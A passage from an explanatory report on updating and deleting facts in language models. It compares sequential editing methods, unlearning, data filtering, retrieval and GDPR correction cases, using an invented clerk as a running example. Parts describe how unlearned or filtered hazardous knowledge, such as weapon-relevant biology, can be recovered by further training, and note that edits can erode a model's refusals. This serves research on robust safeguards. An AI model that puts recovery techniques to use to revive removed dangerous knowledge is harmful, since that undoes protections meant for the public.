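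The cure they propose, REVIVE, filters the changes that another editing method produces. It writes each change as a grid of coefficients, one for every pair of input and output directions, and deletes all coefficients that involve a protected strong direction on either side. Suppose a matrix has only two directions, with σ of 10 and 1, and REVIVE protects the first:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & d \end{pmatrix}$$

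The edit now has to work through d alone. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised one measure of the size of an edited matrix from 106 to 20,947 without the filter and to 163 with it.

Both accounts can be accurate descriptions because they concern different matrices. Edits may cause the largest relative changes in weak directions of the hidden states while the model's abilities depend mostly on strong directions of the weights. But the accounts conflict over what causes the collapse. These hidden states are the outputs of the weight matrix, so if its inputs were spread evenly, weak output directions of the weights would also be weak directions of the hidden states. REVIVE would then be steering edits into the directions that Ren and colleagues consider fragile, yet it preserves the model's abilities. Real inputs are not evenly spread, so this doesn't refute Ren and colleagues' explanation. Measuring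 R in a model edited with REVIVE would be a better test.

Ren and colleagues' own figures better fit the explanation based on strong directions. The table combines two of their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B: how well the ten strongest directions of layer 30's hidden states still lined up with the originals, and how many edited questions the model answered correctly.

| Edits | ROME: alignment | ROME: correct | AlphaEdit: alignment | AlphaEdit: correct |
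|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 80% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.971 | 73% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.274 | 43% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 2% | 0.997 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0% | 0.973 | 74% |

The model edited with ROME failed as it lost the strongest directions in its hidden states. The model edited with AlphaEdit kept those directions and continued to work, although its weaker directions no longer lined up with the originals. These directions describe hidden states, not weights, and losing the strong ones could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

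### How far the weights can move

A third explanation ignores directions and looks at how much the weights change in total. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues compare how methods treat earlier edits. MEMIT's formula takes no account of them, so every edit can add a change of the same size, and the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. AlphaEdit divides, in effect, by a matrix that includes the keys of all earlier edits. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to t, so the largest possible change shrinks like 1/t, and the total is at most a constant times

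$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t} \;\le\; 1 + \log t$$

After 10,000 edits the first bound is 10,000 times its starting value, and the second only about ten times.

Their own method, batch-equivalent editing, adjusts the weights after each edit to match the result of calculating all the edits so far together. This joint calculation uses MEMIT's formula, with each gap between the wanted and existing values measured in the original layer. The formula multiplies one sum over the edits by the inverse of another. Both sums grow in proportion to the number of edits, so the total change stays within a fixed limit however many edits are made.

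These bounds assume that keys and gaps stay limited in size. Most methods compute them from the edited model, where they can grow along with the weights. That would explain why growth becomes explosive just before collapse. The batch-equivalent method can avoid this by computing them from a saved copy of the original weights. It matches the joint calculation exactly only if edits to one layer don't change the keys for the next, and MEMIT's edits do change them.

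Smaller weight changes are not enough by themselves. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues doubled the weight that MEMIT gives to old knowledge, and separately replaced the keys of past edits with keys from randomly chosen subjects. Both methods kept the model's weights somewhat closer to the originals, but fewer edits succeeded. Protecting the actual past edits also kept the weights closer without making fewer edits succeed, because a new edit then avoids the directions that earlier ones used.

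### Methods that resist collapse

By late 2026 several methods could make thousands of edits without destroying a small model. One of them, *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is a learned editor that uses one network to choose which layers to change for each fact and a second to compute the changes. Training rewards the first network when editing only some layers works better than editing all of them.

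| Method | Model in the ability tests | Facts | What happened to general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVIVE | Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | Kept 86% of GLUE performance on average after 10,000 edits |
| HiEdit | Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | Close to the original on most of six tasks after 10,000 edits, and still strong after 20,000 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3 8B | CounterFact and ZsRE | With CounterFact edits, fell from 72.5% to 70.5% on MMLU between 1,000 and 10,000 edits |

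CounterFact contains false facts about well-known subjects, ZsRE contains simple questions with short answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Zhang and colleagues also tested REVIVE with 20,000 edits, but the main results for that run cover edit success and text fluency, not GLUE scores.

This is progress, because in the same GLUE test MEMIT without the filter scored near zero after 3,000 edits and AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. The result weakens any argument that repeated editing must destroy a model. But a 14% average loss on easy tests still matters, and users would find it harder to notice than gibberish.

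The edit counts in these studies are also not directly comparable, because some studies apply edits in batches. Zhang and colleagues applied 10,000 edits in batches of 100, so they changed the weights 100 times. Liu and colleagues applied theirs one at a time and changed the weights 10,000 times. Batching can greatly affect accuracy. On ZsRE with Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 91% on the edited questions after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, according to Zhang and colleagues, but 16% after 8,000 single edits, according to Wang and colleagues. Batching may also explain why studies appear to disagree about filters. Liu and colleagues tested four methods that, like REVIVE, trim each change after another method has computed it, and found that they delayed collapse by only a few hundred single edits. They did not test REVIVE, whose long runs involved no more than 200 changes to the weights. An operator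 who can wait and update facts in weekly batches therefore faces less risk than one who edits each fact as the news arrives.

A method can also leave the rest of a model intact because many of its edits fail. After 8,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B, HiEdit scored 67% on the usual measure of success, which is lenient on this dataset. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, HiEdit scored 32%, and 22% on reworded prompts. AlphaEdit scored 12% and 5% on the same stricter test. On the ZsRE dataset, the model scored 82% after editing with HiEdit, up from 37% before.

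Batch-equivalent editing did better on this point, with 91% of CounterFact edits still working in Qwen3 8B after all 10,000. But only 49% carried over to rewordings, and locality fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8%. The 8.8% suggests that facts close to the edited ones suffered more than the general tests show. It doesn't mean that editing changed nine answers in ten, because even an unedited Qwen3 4B scores only about 14% on that locality test in *BetaEdit*.

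### Code, larger models and facts that matter

Software is a natural use for repeated edits, because each new version of a library can rename or withdraw many functions at once. *Lightweight Model Editing for LLMs to Correct Deprecated API Recommendations* (2025) tested ten methods on three code models, using more than 70 outdated functions from eight Python libraries. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, was best at making the models write the current function, but it also disturbed knowledge that the edits should have left alone. In Ren and colleagues' tests of long series of edits, AdaLoRA scored zero on all four measures in Llama 3.1 8B after the full ZsRE set. A programmer would probably notice a call to a function that no longer exists, since the program stops with an error. It would be harder to notice if the disturbed knowledge led the model to write code that still runs but does something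 slightly different.

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model that Ren and colleagues edited has 14 billion weights, and the models in the table of resistant methods have 8 billion. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* found that larger models withstood editing better than small ones, so the limits may be higher for a frontier model, but these results are not enough to determine them.

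The choice of facts is just as narrow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only structured facts from general domains. Editing 10,000 false statements about celebrities into a model is a convenient stress test, but it doesn't show how a year of corrections to a hospital's model would affect its advice on drug doses, or how updates after each new budget would affect a model's answers about tax. GLUE and MMLU wouldn't reveal most such errors. The main results for REVIVE, HiEdit and batch-equivalent editing also don't include tests for bias or for whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests. The 2024 studies found both kinds of damage in models that still wrote fluently.

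## Deleting facts from a model and from a database

Some claims need to be deleted rather than updated. Suppose a local news site confused two people and wrote that Ingrid Moe, an invented ticket clerk at Norvale, had been convicted of theft. The site has since withdrawn the article, but an operator still has a copy in the document store that its chatbot searches, and the chatbot's language model was trained on another copy. Moe asks the operator to delete the claim.

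In the document store, an engineer searches for Moe's name, finds the article and deletes it. The chatbot can't retrieve that copy again, and every other document stays as it was. Makovska (2026) points out in *Memory Undone* that deletion also has to reach any copies, caches and data derived from the original. A stored summary of news about Norvale, for instance, might repeat the claim. Still, each copy is a separate item, and the engineer can search for it again afterwards.

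A language model stores a fact across many weights that it also uses for other facts, so it has no single record to delete. An engineer can change those weights but can check the result only by testing the model. If the operator has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### What counts as deletion

Researchers call the attempt to remove something from a trained model unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define its goal by a comparison. Let $D$ be the training text, $D_f$ the part to forget, $A$ the training process and $U$ the unlearning method. The aim is

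$$U(A(D), D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

For Moe, the right-hand side is the model the operator would have had if the training text had never included the article. Retraining without the article would produce that model, but few operators would pay to do that for one person.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal. A model that has learned to refuse questions about Moe only suppresses the claim. A tester who counts how often the model repeats the claim can't tell suppression from deletion.

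Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights reveal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It was 1948, but if it had been 1949, training would have produced different weights. After complete removal, nobody could work out from the weights which year was right. If $Y$ is the answer and $\theta$ the trained weights, this means

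$$I(U(\theta);\ Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help anyone guess the other.

### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The engineer adjusts the weights to make the article's words less likely, and after enough repetitions the model stops producing the claim.

The method has no natural stopping point. The loss on a word with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Cutting the probability of "theft" from 1% to one in a million triples the loss, although no user would notice the difference, and the extra pushing can damage whatever else those weights do. A variant called gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on text that the model should remember:

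$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects other knowledge better but weakens the forgetting. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the first term with a penalty that grows with the probability the model assigns to the target text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Training pushes the hidden states in a few layers towards random values when the model reads text about the target, and keeps them close to their original values otherwise. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the target. Circuit breaking is similar, but it turns the hidden states at right angles to their original direction.

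Other methods overwrite the answer, using the same kind of training as an edit. The new answer may be "I don't know", a refusal, a random label or a wrong answer. Only the first two would help Moe, since a different invented crime would be no better. Overwriting can also leave a clue to the old answer. Deeb and Roger tested a version that trains the model on every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The right answer is then the only one the training didn't reinforce, so the weights still depend on it.

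Some methods alter the input, filter the model's reasoning or adjust its internal activations while it answers, without changing the weights. According to *K-Bench* (2026), these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge in the model.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes an attribute such as gender from a model's hidden states. Suppose a classifier can tell from a hidden state $h$ whether a biography describes a man or a woman, and that the difference lies along one direction $u$ of length 1. Erasure subtracts the part of $h$ that lies in that direction:

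$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

The classifier now has nothing to work with. If other directions also reveal gender, the procedure removes those too.

Pinter and Elhadad consider erasure better defined than editing for three reasons. It removes general, well-identified concepts such as gender, race and age, while it is often unclear what counts as a single fact. It transforms the numbers after the model has computed them, so the model stays fixed, which makes accountability easier than with a model that keeps changing. Testers can also state in advance which attribute they are removing and measure whether they succeeded.

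If a classifier cannot find a fact in a model's hidden states, the fact may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that small classifiers could not read the target knowledge from models treated with RMU, yet adversarial prompts still extracted it.

Concept erasure wouldn't help Moe much either. It targets general attributes that run through thousands of texts, and her supposed conviction isn't one of them. Erasing the concept of theft would remove far too much. Pinter and Elhadad only suggest that researchers look into extending erasure to some aspects of factuality, such as whether a fact is still current.

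### Whether the information is gone

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to test whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and applied an unlearning method to all of them in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and asked it about 157 others. If the model could answer those questions again, it must have kept the facts, because learning the 628 wouldn't help it guess the others.

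The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that removed at most 5% of the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy on questions left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Most of the hidden facts came back even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

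The 88% includes lucky guesses, because the questions had four options and guessing alone gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 80%, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of about 70%. Counting only the part of each score above 25%, the model would still have recovered about 83%.

Deeb and Roger got different results for random birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model shortly before removing them. The model recovered most of the birthdays after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so the lower rates are close to what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are stored more superficially in the model. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look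 more effective than it is.

To check that their test could find well-hidden facts, they also hid some themselves. They trained a model on the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test might still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, because retraining on some might not reveal the others. Moe's case may also be easier than theirs, because Llama had already learned their historical dates well, whereas the claim about Moe appeared in one obscure article.

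Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing six methods on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. One method, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, cut accuracy on the target text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. A single round of training on that text restored it to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the information was hidden rather than deleted, because the retraining used the text the model was supposed to have forgotten and could have taught it again. But Xu and colleagues also saw slower recovery after training on other text.

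They then sent the model up to 100 deletion requests in a row, which is closer to what an operator would face. Much as with repeated edits, performance often collapsed on everything, not just on the target text. Retraining could undo the collapse at moderate settings but not at stronger ones. They found one case in which targeted forgetting seemed irreversible and did little other harm.

Operators can also undo a deletion by accident. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that further training on harmless text can revive supposedly removed knowledge, even if that text doesn't include the forgotten examples. So a routine update to the chatbot could bring back the claim about Moe.

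Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the unlearning method NPO cut a model's accuracy on a set of four-choice biology questions to 26%, about what guessing would give, but a short retraining raised it to 51%. The paper's own method prevented this recovery. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports better resistance when unlearning concentrates on the weights that matter most for the target knowledge and spares those that matter for other knowledge. These results are evidence that unlearning can do more than hide knowledge. However, each result covers only particular kinds of retraining, and a stronger attempt might still recover the knowledge.

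*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a more thorough approach. It trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the outputs of a model that has already undergone unlearning. Because the new network learns from those outputs, knowledge that remains in the old model but doesn't appear in them is much less likely to carry over. This method requires a whole new training run.

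Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed systems that combine a model with retrieval, memory and tools. They concluded that even a successful test of the model isn't enough to show that a fact is gone from external stores or will still be gone after later updates. For example, Moe's claim could remain in the chatbot's notes on an old conversation and return from there.

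### Models that hold fewer facts to begin with

An operator would have less to delete if the model had never learned the claim. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025, later retitled with "Limited" in place of "Large"), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to keep facts in general out of a model. They had a language model mark specific facts, such as a person's date of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, and copied 54.6 million of them into a database. They then inserted a database lookup before each marked fact in the training text. The new model was trained to write the lookup but not to predict the fact that followed, so training did little to make it memorize the fact.

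After training, the model writes until it needs such a fact, sends a query like "Napoleon, birth date" to the database, and uses the answer to continue. A version with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. The model with lookups did as well as the ordinary model on tests of language understanding. But the lookups make training and use require more computation, and the method handles only simple facts about people, places and other named things.

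To delete a fact from a database, the operator deletes its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, by removing the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those authors, and the model did no worse at other things. NPO, which trains the model itself to forget, did make it worse at other things.

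The model still stored some facts in its weights. With the database switched off, it correctly completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements, down from 58.1% with the database on. In biographies, 12.8% of its statements were correct without the database, almost as high a share as the ordinary model's. Either the ordinary model had memorized very little, or the new one had memorized nearly as much despite its training. So removing the entry on Moe would stop the database from supplying the claim, but the model might still produce it. Pinter and Elhadad describe editing an external fact store as no different from updating a database, but they also cite Zhu and colleagues' view that one earlier design with such a store required changing the network too.

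Filtering leaves the unwanted text out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which cut about 8% of the main training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. On fill-in questions about the filtered subject, these models did no better than chance, and their other abilities showed no loss. They learned little about the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking, by contrast, quickly failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

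The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the context supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a weakness, since a user might supply dangerous information. But they point out that a company could keep sensitive documents in a database that only trusted users' chats can draw on. It can't easily restrict facts in the weights this way, because the weights are the same for every user.

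They also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training text, hoping to displace the knowledge that remained. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned to guess better even from false biology.

Filtering seems to suit precise facts that come from a few documents, such as Moe's supposed conviction. A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and it harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did. In their largest models, reaching a given level of medical skill took about 7,000 times as much computation as without the filter. But Moe can complain only once the model has repeated the claim, and by then a filter can help only the next model.

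*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that a chosen subject can be deleted later. During training, text on that subject can change only one reserved group of weights, while the rest of the model learns to work with that group switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This might work for a whole subject, but a developer could not reserve a group of weights for every private person who might later complain.

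Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorized material from a trained model without needing a list of what to forget. They measured how much the model's average error would rise if its weights moved in various directions. The rise is large for directions that many texts depend on, but very small for a direction used to recite one particular passage, even though that passage depends on it heavily. They therefore deleted the directions with little effect on average error from three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

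| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering with a source in the context | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model remained good at reading answers from a document, which retrieval requires. This partly supports Pinter and Elhadad's assumption that developers can separate facts from skill with language. The separation wasn't clean, because arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but recall of who runs which company fell by 78%. The method would therefore probably erase the name of Norvale's chief executive along with the claim about Moe.

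### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 a right to have data about them erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing.

The privacy group noyb tested these rights in April 2024, when it complained to Austria's data protection authority about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction wasn't possible, and hadn't disclosed what data it processed or where it came from. CPO Magazine reported that Lukasz Olejnik,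 a researcher in Poland, had complained in August 2023 about errors in a biography that ChatGPT wrote, and that OpenAI refused to correct those too.

noyb filed a second complaint in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely claimed that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The story used his full name and some details that resembled his real life. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory information and fine-tune the model to prevent similar errors, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. noyb also argued that a disclaimer could not excuse the error.

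Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the Norwegian complaint was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission in October 2026. Neither of noyb's complaints seems to have led to a fine. In a separate case, Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. This was the only fine counted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

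The Norwegian man's position differs from Moe's. An article about Moe existed, so the operator can at least define what the model should forget. Jansen stresses that hallucinations are newly generated content, not copies of errors in the training data. If no document ever accused the Norwegian man, the set $D_f$ is empty, and retraining without it would produce a model with the same tendency to invent crimes. Unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' strict sense can't fix that tendency. OpenAI could instead train the model to refuse such questions, edit in a true statement, or block the output.

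Jansen also asks whether a hallucination about a real person legally counts as personal data in the first place. In his view, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story would probably qualify, since it combined a real name and real details with an apparently factual account.

Search can correct what ChatGPT tells users without changing the weights. Suppose Norvale's operator makes its chatbot search a register of corrections before it answers any question about a named person. The chatbot then finds an entry stating that Moe has no conviction, and answers accordingly. The operator would have a good argument that it has taken a reasonable step towards accuracy, because users now see the right answer. The argument would be even better for an invented claim, because the weights may hold a tendency to make things up but no particular falsehood to erase.

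The argument fails if the search doesn't always run, because the falsehood could then reach someone again. A customer might use the same model without the search, or ask about "the Norvale clerk who stole money" and never mention Moe's name. The falsehood could also get through if the model ignores the correction, or if the search finds an old copy of the false article on another site.

Correcting the answer is also a weaker response to a request for erasure. The GDPR treats restriction, which means keeping data but limiting its use, as a separate remedy from erasure. A claim that stays in the weights while a search corrects the answer looks more like restricted data than erased data. If someone can get the claim out again with a little further training, it is hard to argue that the weights aren't a record of Moe in the ordinary sense. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reads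 the GDPR in a similar way and proposes testing whether someone could still identify or reconstruct the person from what remains in a model. The test is only a researchers' proposal, and the legal question remains open.

For now, the operator's best response to Moe would be to delete the article from the document store, add the correction to the register, and keep the article out of the next training run. Until a new model replaces the current one, the operator can't promise that the claim is gone.

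## How retrieval supplies a fact, and how it compares with editing

A correction in a document store helps a user only if the system finds it and the model then uses it. If the search fails, a chatbot may answer "Ruth Keller", as it would have without the correction. Since 2025, several groups have measured how these failures compare with those of editing.

### From a press release to an answer

Suppose a travel company's chatbot answers from a store of news and company documents, and someone has just added Norvale's press release about Daniel Osei.

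A program splits each document into passages, often about a hundred words long. The split can make a fact harder to find. If one passage ends with "Norvale's board has chosen a new chief executive" and the next begins with "Daniel Osei will start in April", the passage that names Osei doesn't mention Norvale, so a search for the company could miss it.

A separate network, called an embedding model, then converts every passage into a list of several hundred numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program saves the lists in an index. If the company updates the index once a week, the chatbot may be unable to find the press release for days after it is added to the store.

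When a user asks "Who runs Norvale?", the embedding model converts the question into a list $q$ in the same way. The system compares $q$ with the list $d$ for each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers and the question's list were (3, 4), the ranking might look like this.

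| Passage | List | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Old profile of Ruth Keller, chief executive of Norvale | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Press release about Osei | (24, 7) | 0.80 |
| Norvale's winter timetable | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

The old profile ranks first because it is all about running Norvale, while the press release is mostly about new ships. The formula doesn't account for a passage's date or whether it is true. A system that fetched only the closest match would give the model the profile of Keller and nothing about Osei.

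Some systems instead rank passages by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard method, gives rare words such as "Norvale" more weight than common ones such as "runs". It works well for names but can miss a passage that uses a description such as "the ferry operator" rather than the name. In very large stores, search programs save time by skipping most comparisons, so they occasionally miss the best passage.

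The system then puts the top few passages in the model's context with the question, and the model writes an answer. The system may miss the right passage if it includes too few, but including too many adds delay and irrelevant text. Even with the right passage in the context, the model may misread it or answer from its weights instead.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, built a small version of this pipeline. It embeds each new fact, fetches the one closest to the question, and passes the fact and the question to a model trained to reason from supplied facts. That training changes the weights once, and every later update goes into the store. They report 89% on reworded questions with 20,000 to 30,000 facts stored.

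### Search agents

A single search can't easily answer "Where did the chief executive of Norvale go to university?", because a biography of Osei written before the appointment won't mention Norvale. A search agent handles this by letting the model decide what to look up. The model writes a query, reads the results, opens a page or two, and writes another query based on what it found. Here it would look up Norvale's chief executive, then Osei's education, and stop once it had an answer.

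An agent can write a poor query, open a page that copies an old article, or stop too early. Its mistakes also carry into later steps. If the first search returns Keller, the agent may go on to find Keller's university, and the answer will look well researched. If a task takes four independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed about 66% of the time. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, so they may succeed more often than that on real tasks.

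A less obvious failure is that a system can miss an updated fact because of how it divides up a question. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where was the current First Lady of the United States born?" Suppose the store contains a new fact about who is president. If the model's first step is "Who is the First Lady?", it may find no match in the store, answer from its training, and never reach the update. The paper's method searches the store before dividing up the question, so that the stored facts can guide the division. If the resulting steps never use an update, the system backtracks and tries another division.

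They tested this on about 2,000 cases whose questions require chains of facts, with all the edits in the store at once. Llama 3 8B answered 55% of the cases correctly with their method and 14% with MeLLo, the earlier retrieval system that Markowitz and colleagues criticized as cumbersome. When the same edits were made to its weights instead, the model answered 5% correctly with ROME and 6% with MEMIT, even when it reasoned step by step. A case counted as correct if the model got any one of three wordings of the question right, so a user who asked only once would have received correct answers less often with every method.

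Searching more doesn't reliably help. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of three memory systems that let agents look up stored information, using 40 tasks and three language models. Two of the systems helped agents get further with their tasks, but agents almost never completed a whole task, and fetching more material didn't consistently bring more progress. Searching more may work better for questions with many parts. In August 2026 OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested agents on questions that each ask for many facts, with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol with 25 turns had the best score, 84.0%, on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items.

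### How many facts fit in the weights

A database can grow as facts accumulate, but a model has a fixed number of weights. Suppose a model has to know $N$ facts, each with $M$ possible values, and no fact helps anyone guess another. There are then $M^N$ possible sets of answers. Weights that take up $B$ bits can be in only $2^B$ different states, and each set of answers needs its own state. Therefore

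$$2^B \ge M^N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge N \log_2 M$$

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves a bound of this form for models that make no errors.

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) compare this limit with what a model can do with a database. They proved that a model answering from memory needs a number of weights at least proportional to the number of facts. With the right lookup tool, the same small network can answer questions about a thousand people or a billion, because it only has to turn each question into a query such as "find birthplace for Kim Perial" and report the result.

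Their experiments agreed with the theory. In a talk on the work, Odonnat (2026) showed that the model size needed to recall 95% of a set of facts rose in line with the number of facts for models that memorized them, but stopped rising past a certain number of facts for models with a database. With fewer facts than that, the models with a database had also partly memorized them, and failed when given a database with different contents. They learned to write general queries only once there were too many facts to memorize.

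The team also trained existing models, with up to 8 billion weights, on tens of thousands of new facts. Memorizing the facts took many training steps and lowered the models' scores on a common-sense test, while learning to use the database took few steps and left the scores almost unchanged.

A model can store only so many facts, but that limit probably isn't why leading models fail to recall who runs Norvale. A fact with 1,000 possible values takes about 10 bits. *KARLA* (2026), which presents a lookup method, cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, Pinter and Elhadad's 100 million facts would fit in about 500 million weights, and ten facts for every item in Wikidata would need a little over 5 billion. A large model has room for that, even though it needs most of its weights for other things. Real facts are also related to one another,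 and Odonnat found that this makes them easier to store.

Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that frontier models have encoded nearly all the facts tested but fail to recall many of them. If so, adding weights won't fix most of the errors, and an edit may often insert a fact that the model already holds.

A small addition to the weights can run out of space for new facts sooner. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes updates to a model with 1.7 billion weights that keep every change within narrow limits. One version recalled about 41% of 10,000 invented facts. Another, given 100,000 facts, recalled only 3.6%, worse than guessing. An operator who overfills such an update may lose most of the facts it held, not just the excess.

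The proof in favour of lookup assumes that the tool returns the right record. In the experiments, the database held one clean value for each name and attribute, so the tool didn't have to split documents or rank passages. The proof shows that the model's size need not grow with the number of facts, but it doesn't cover how hard it becomes to find one press release among a billion documents.

### What search adds to leading models

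*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, has one part that models answer from memory and another where they can search the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for Claude come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
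| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the gain from search. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (August 2026), which uses the same questions with and without search, reports that search raised the accuracy of four 2026 models by between 34.2 and 76.4 points. The model that gained most must have answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly on its own. Search also shrank the gap between the best and worst models from about 48 points to under 6. The comparison favours a particular search product, so its ranking of search services should be treated with caution, but the differences between services were tiny compared with the gain from searching.

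Models are also getting better at recalling facts from memory. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short, deliberately hard questions that models answer without search, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still failed to answer more than a quarter of the questions correctly.

These percentages give no credit either to a model that says it doesn't know or to one that confidently gives the wrong name, though the difference matters a great deal to users. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Declined questions may also partly explain the low score for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and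 the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. The new scores are a better measure of what a model can recall, but a worse guide to how often it would mislead someone who asked an ordinary question.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

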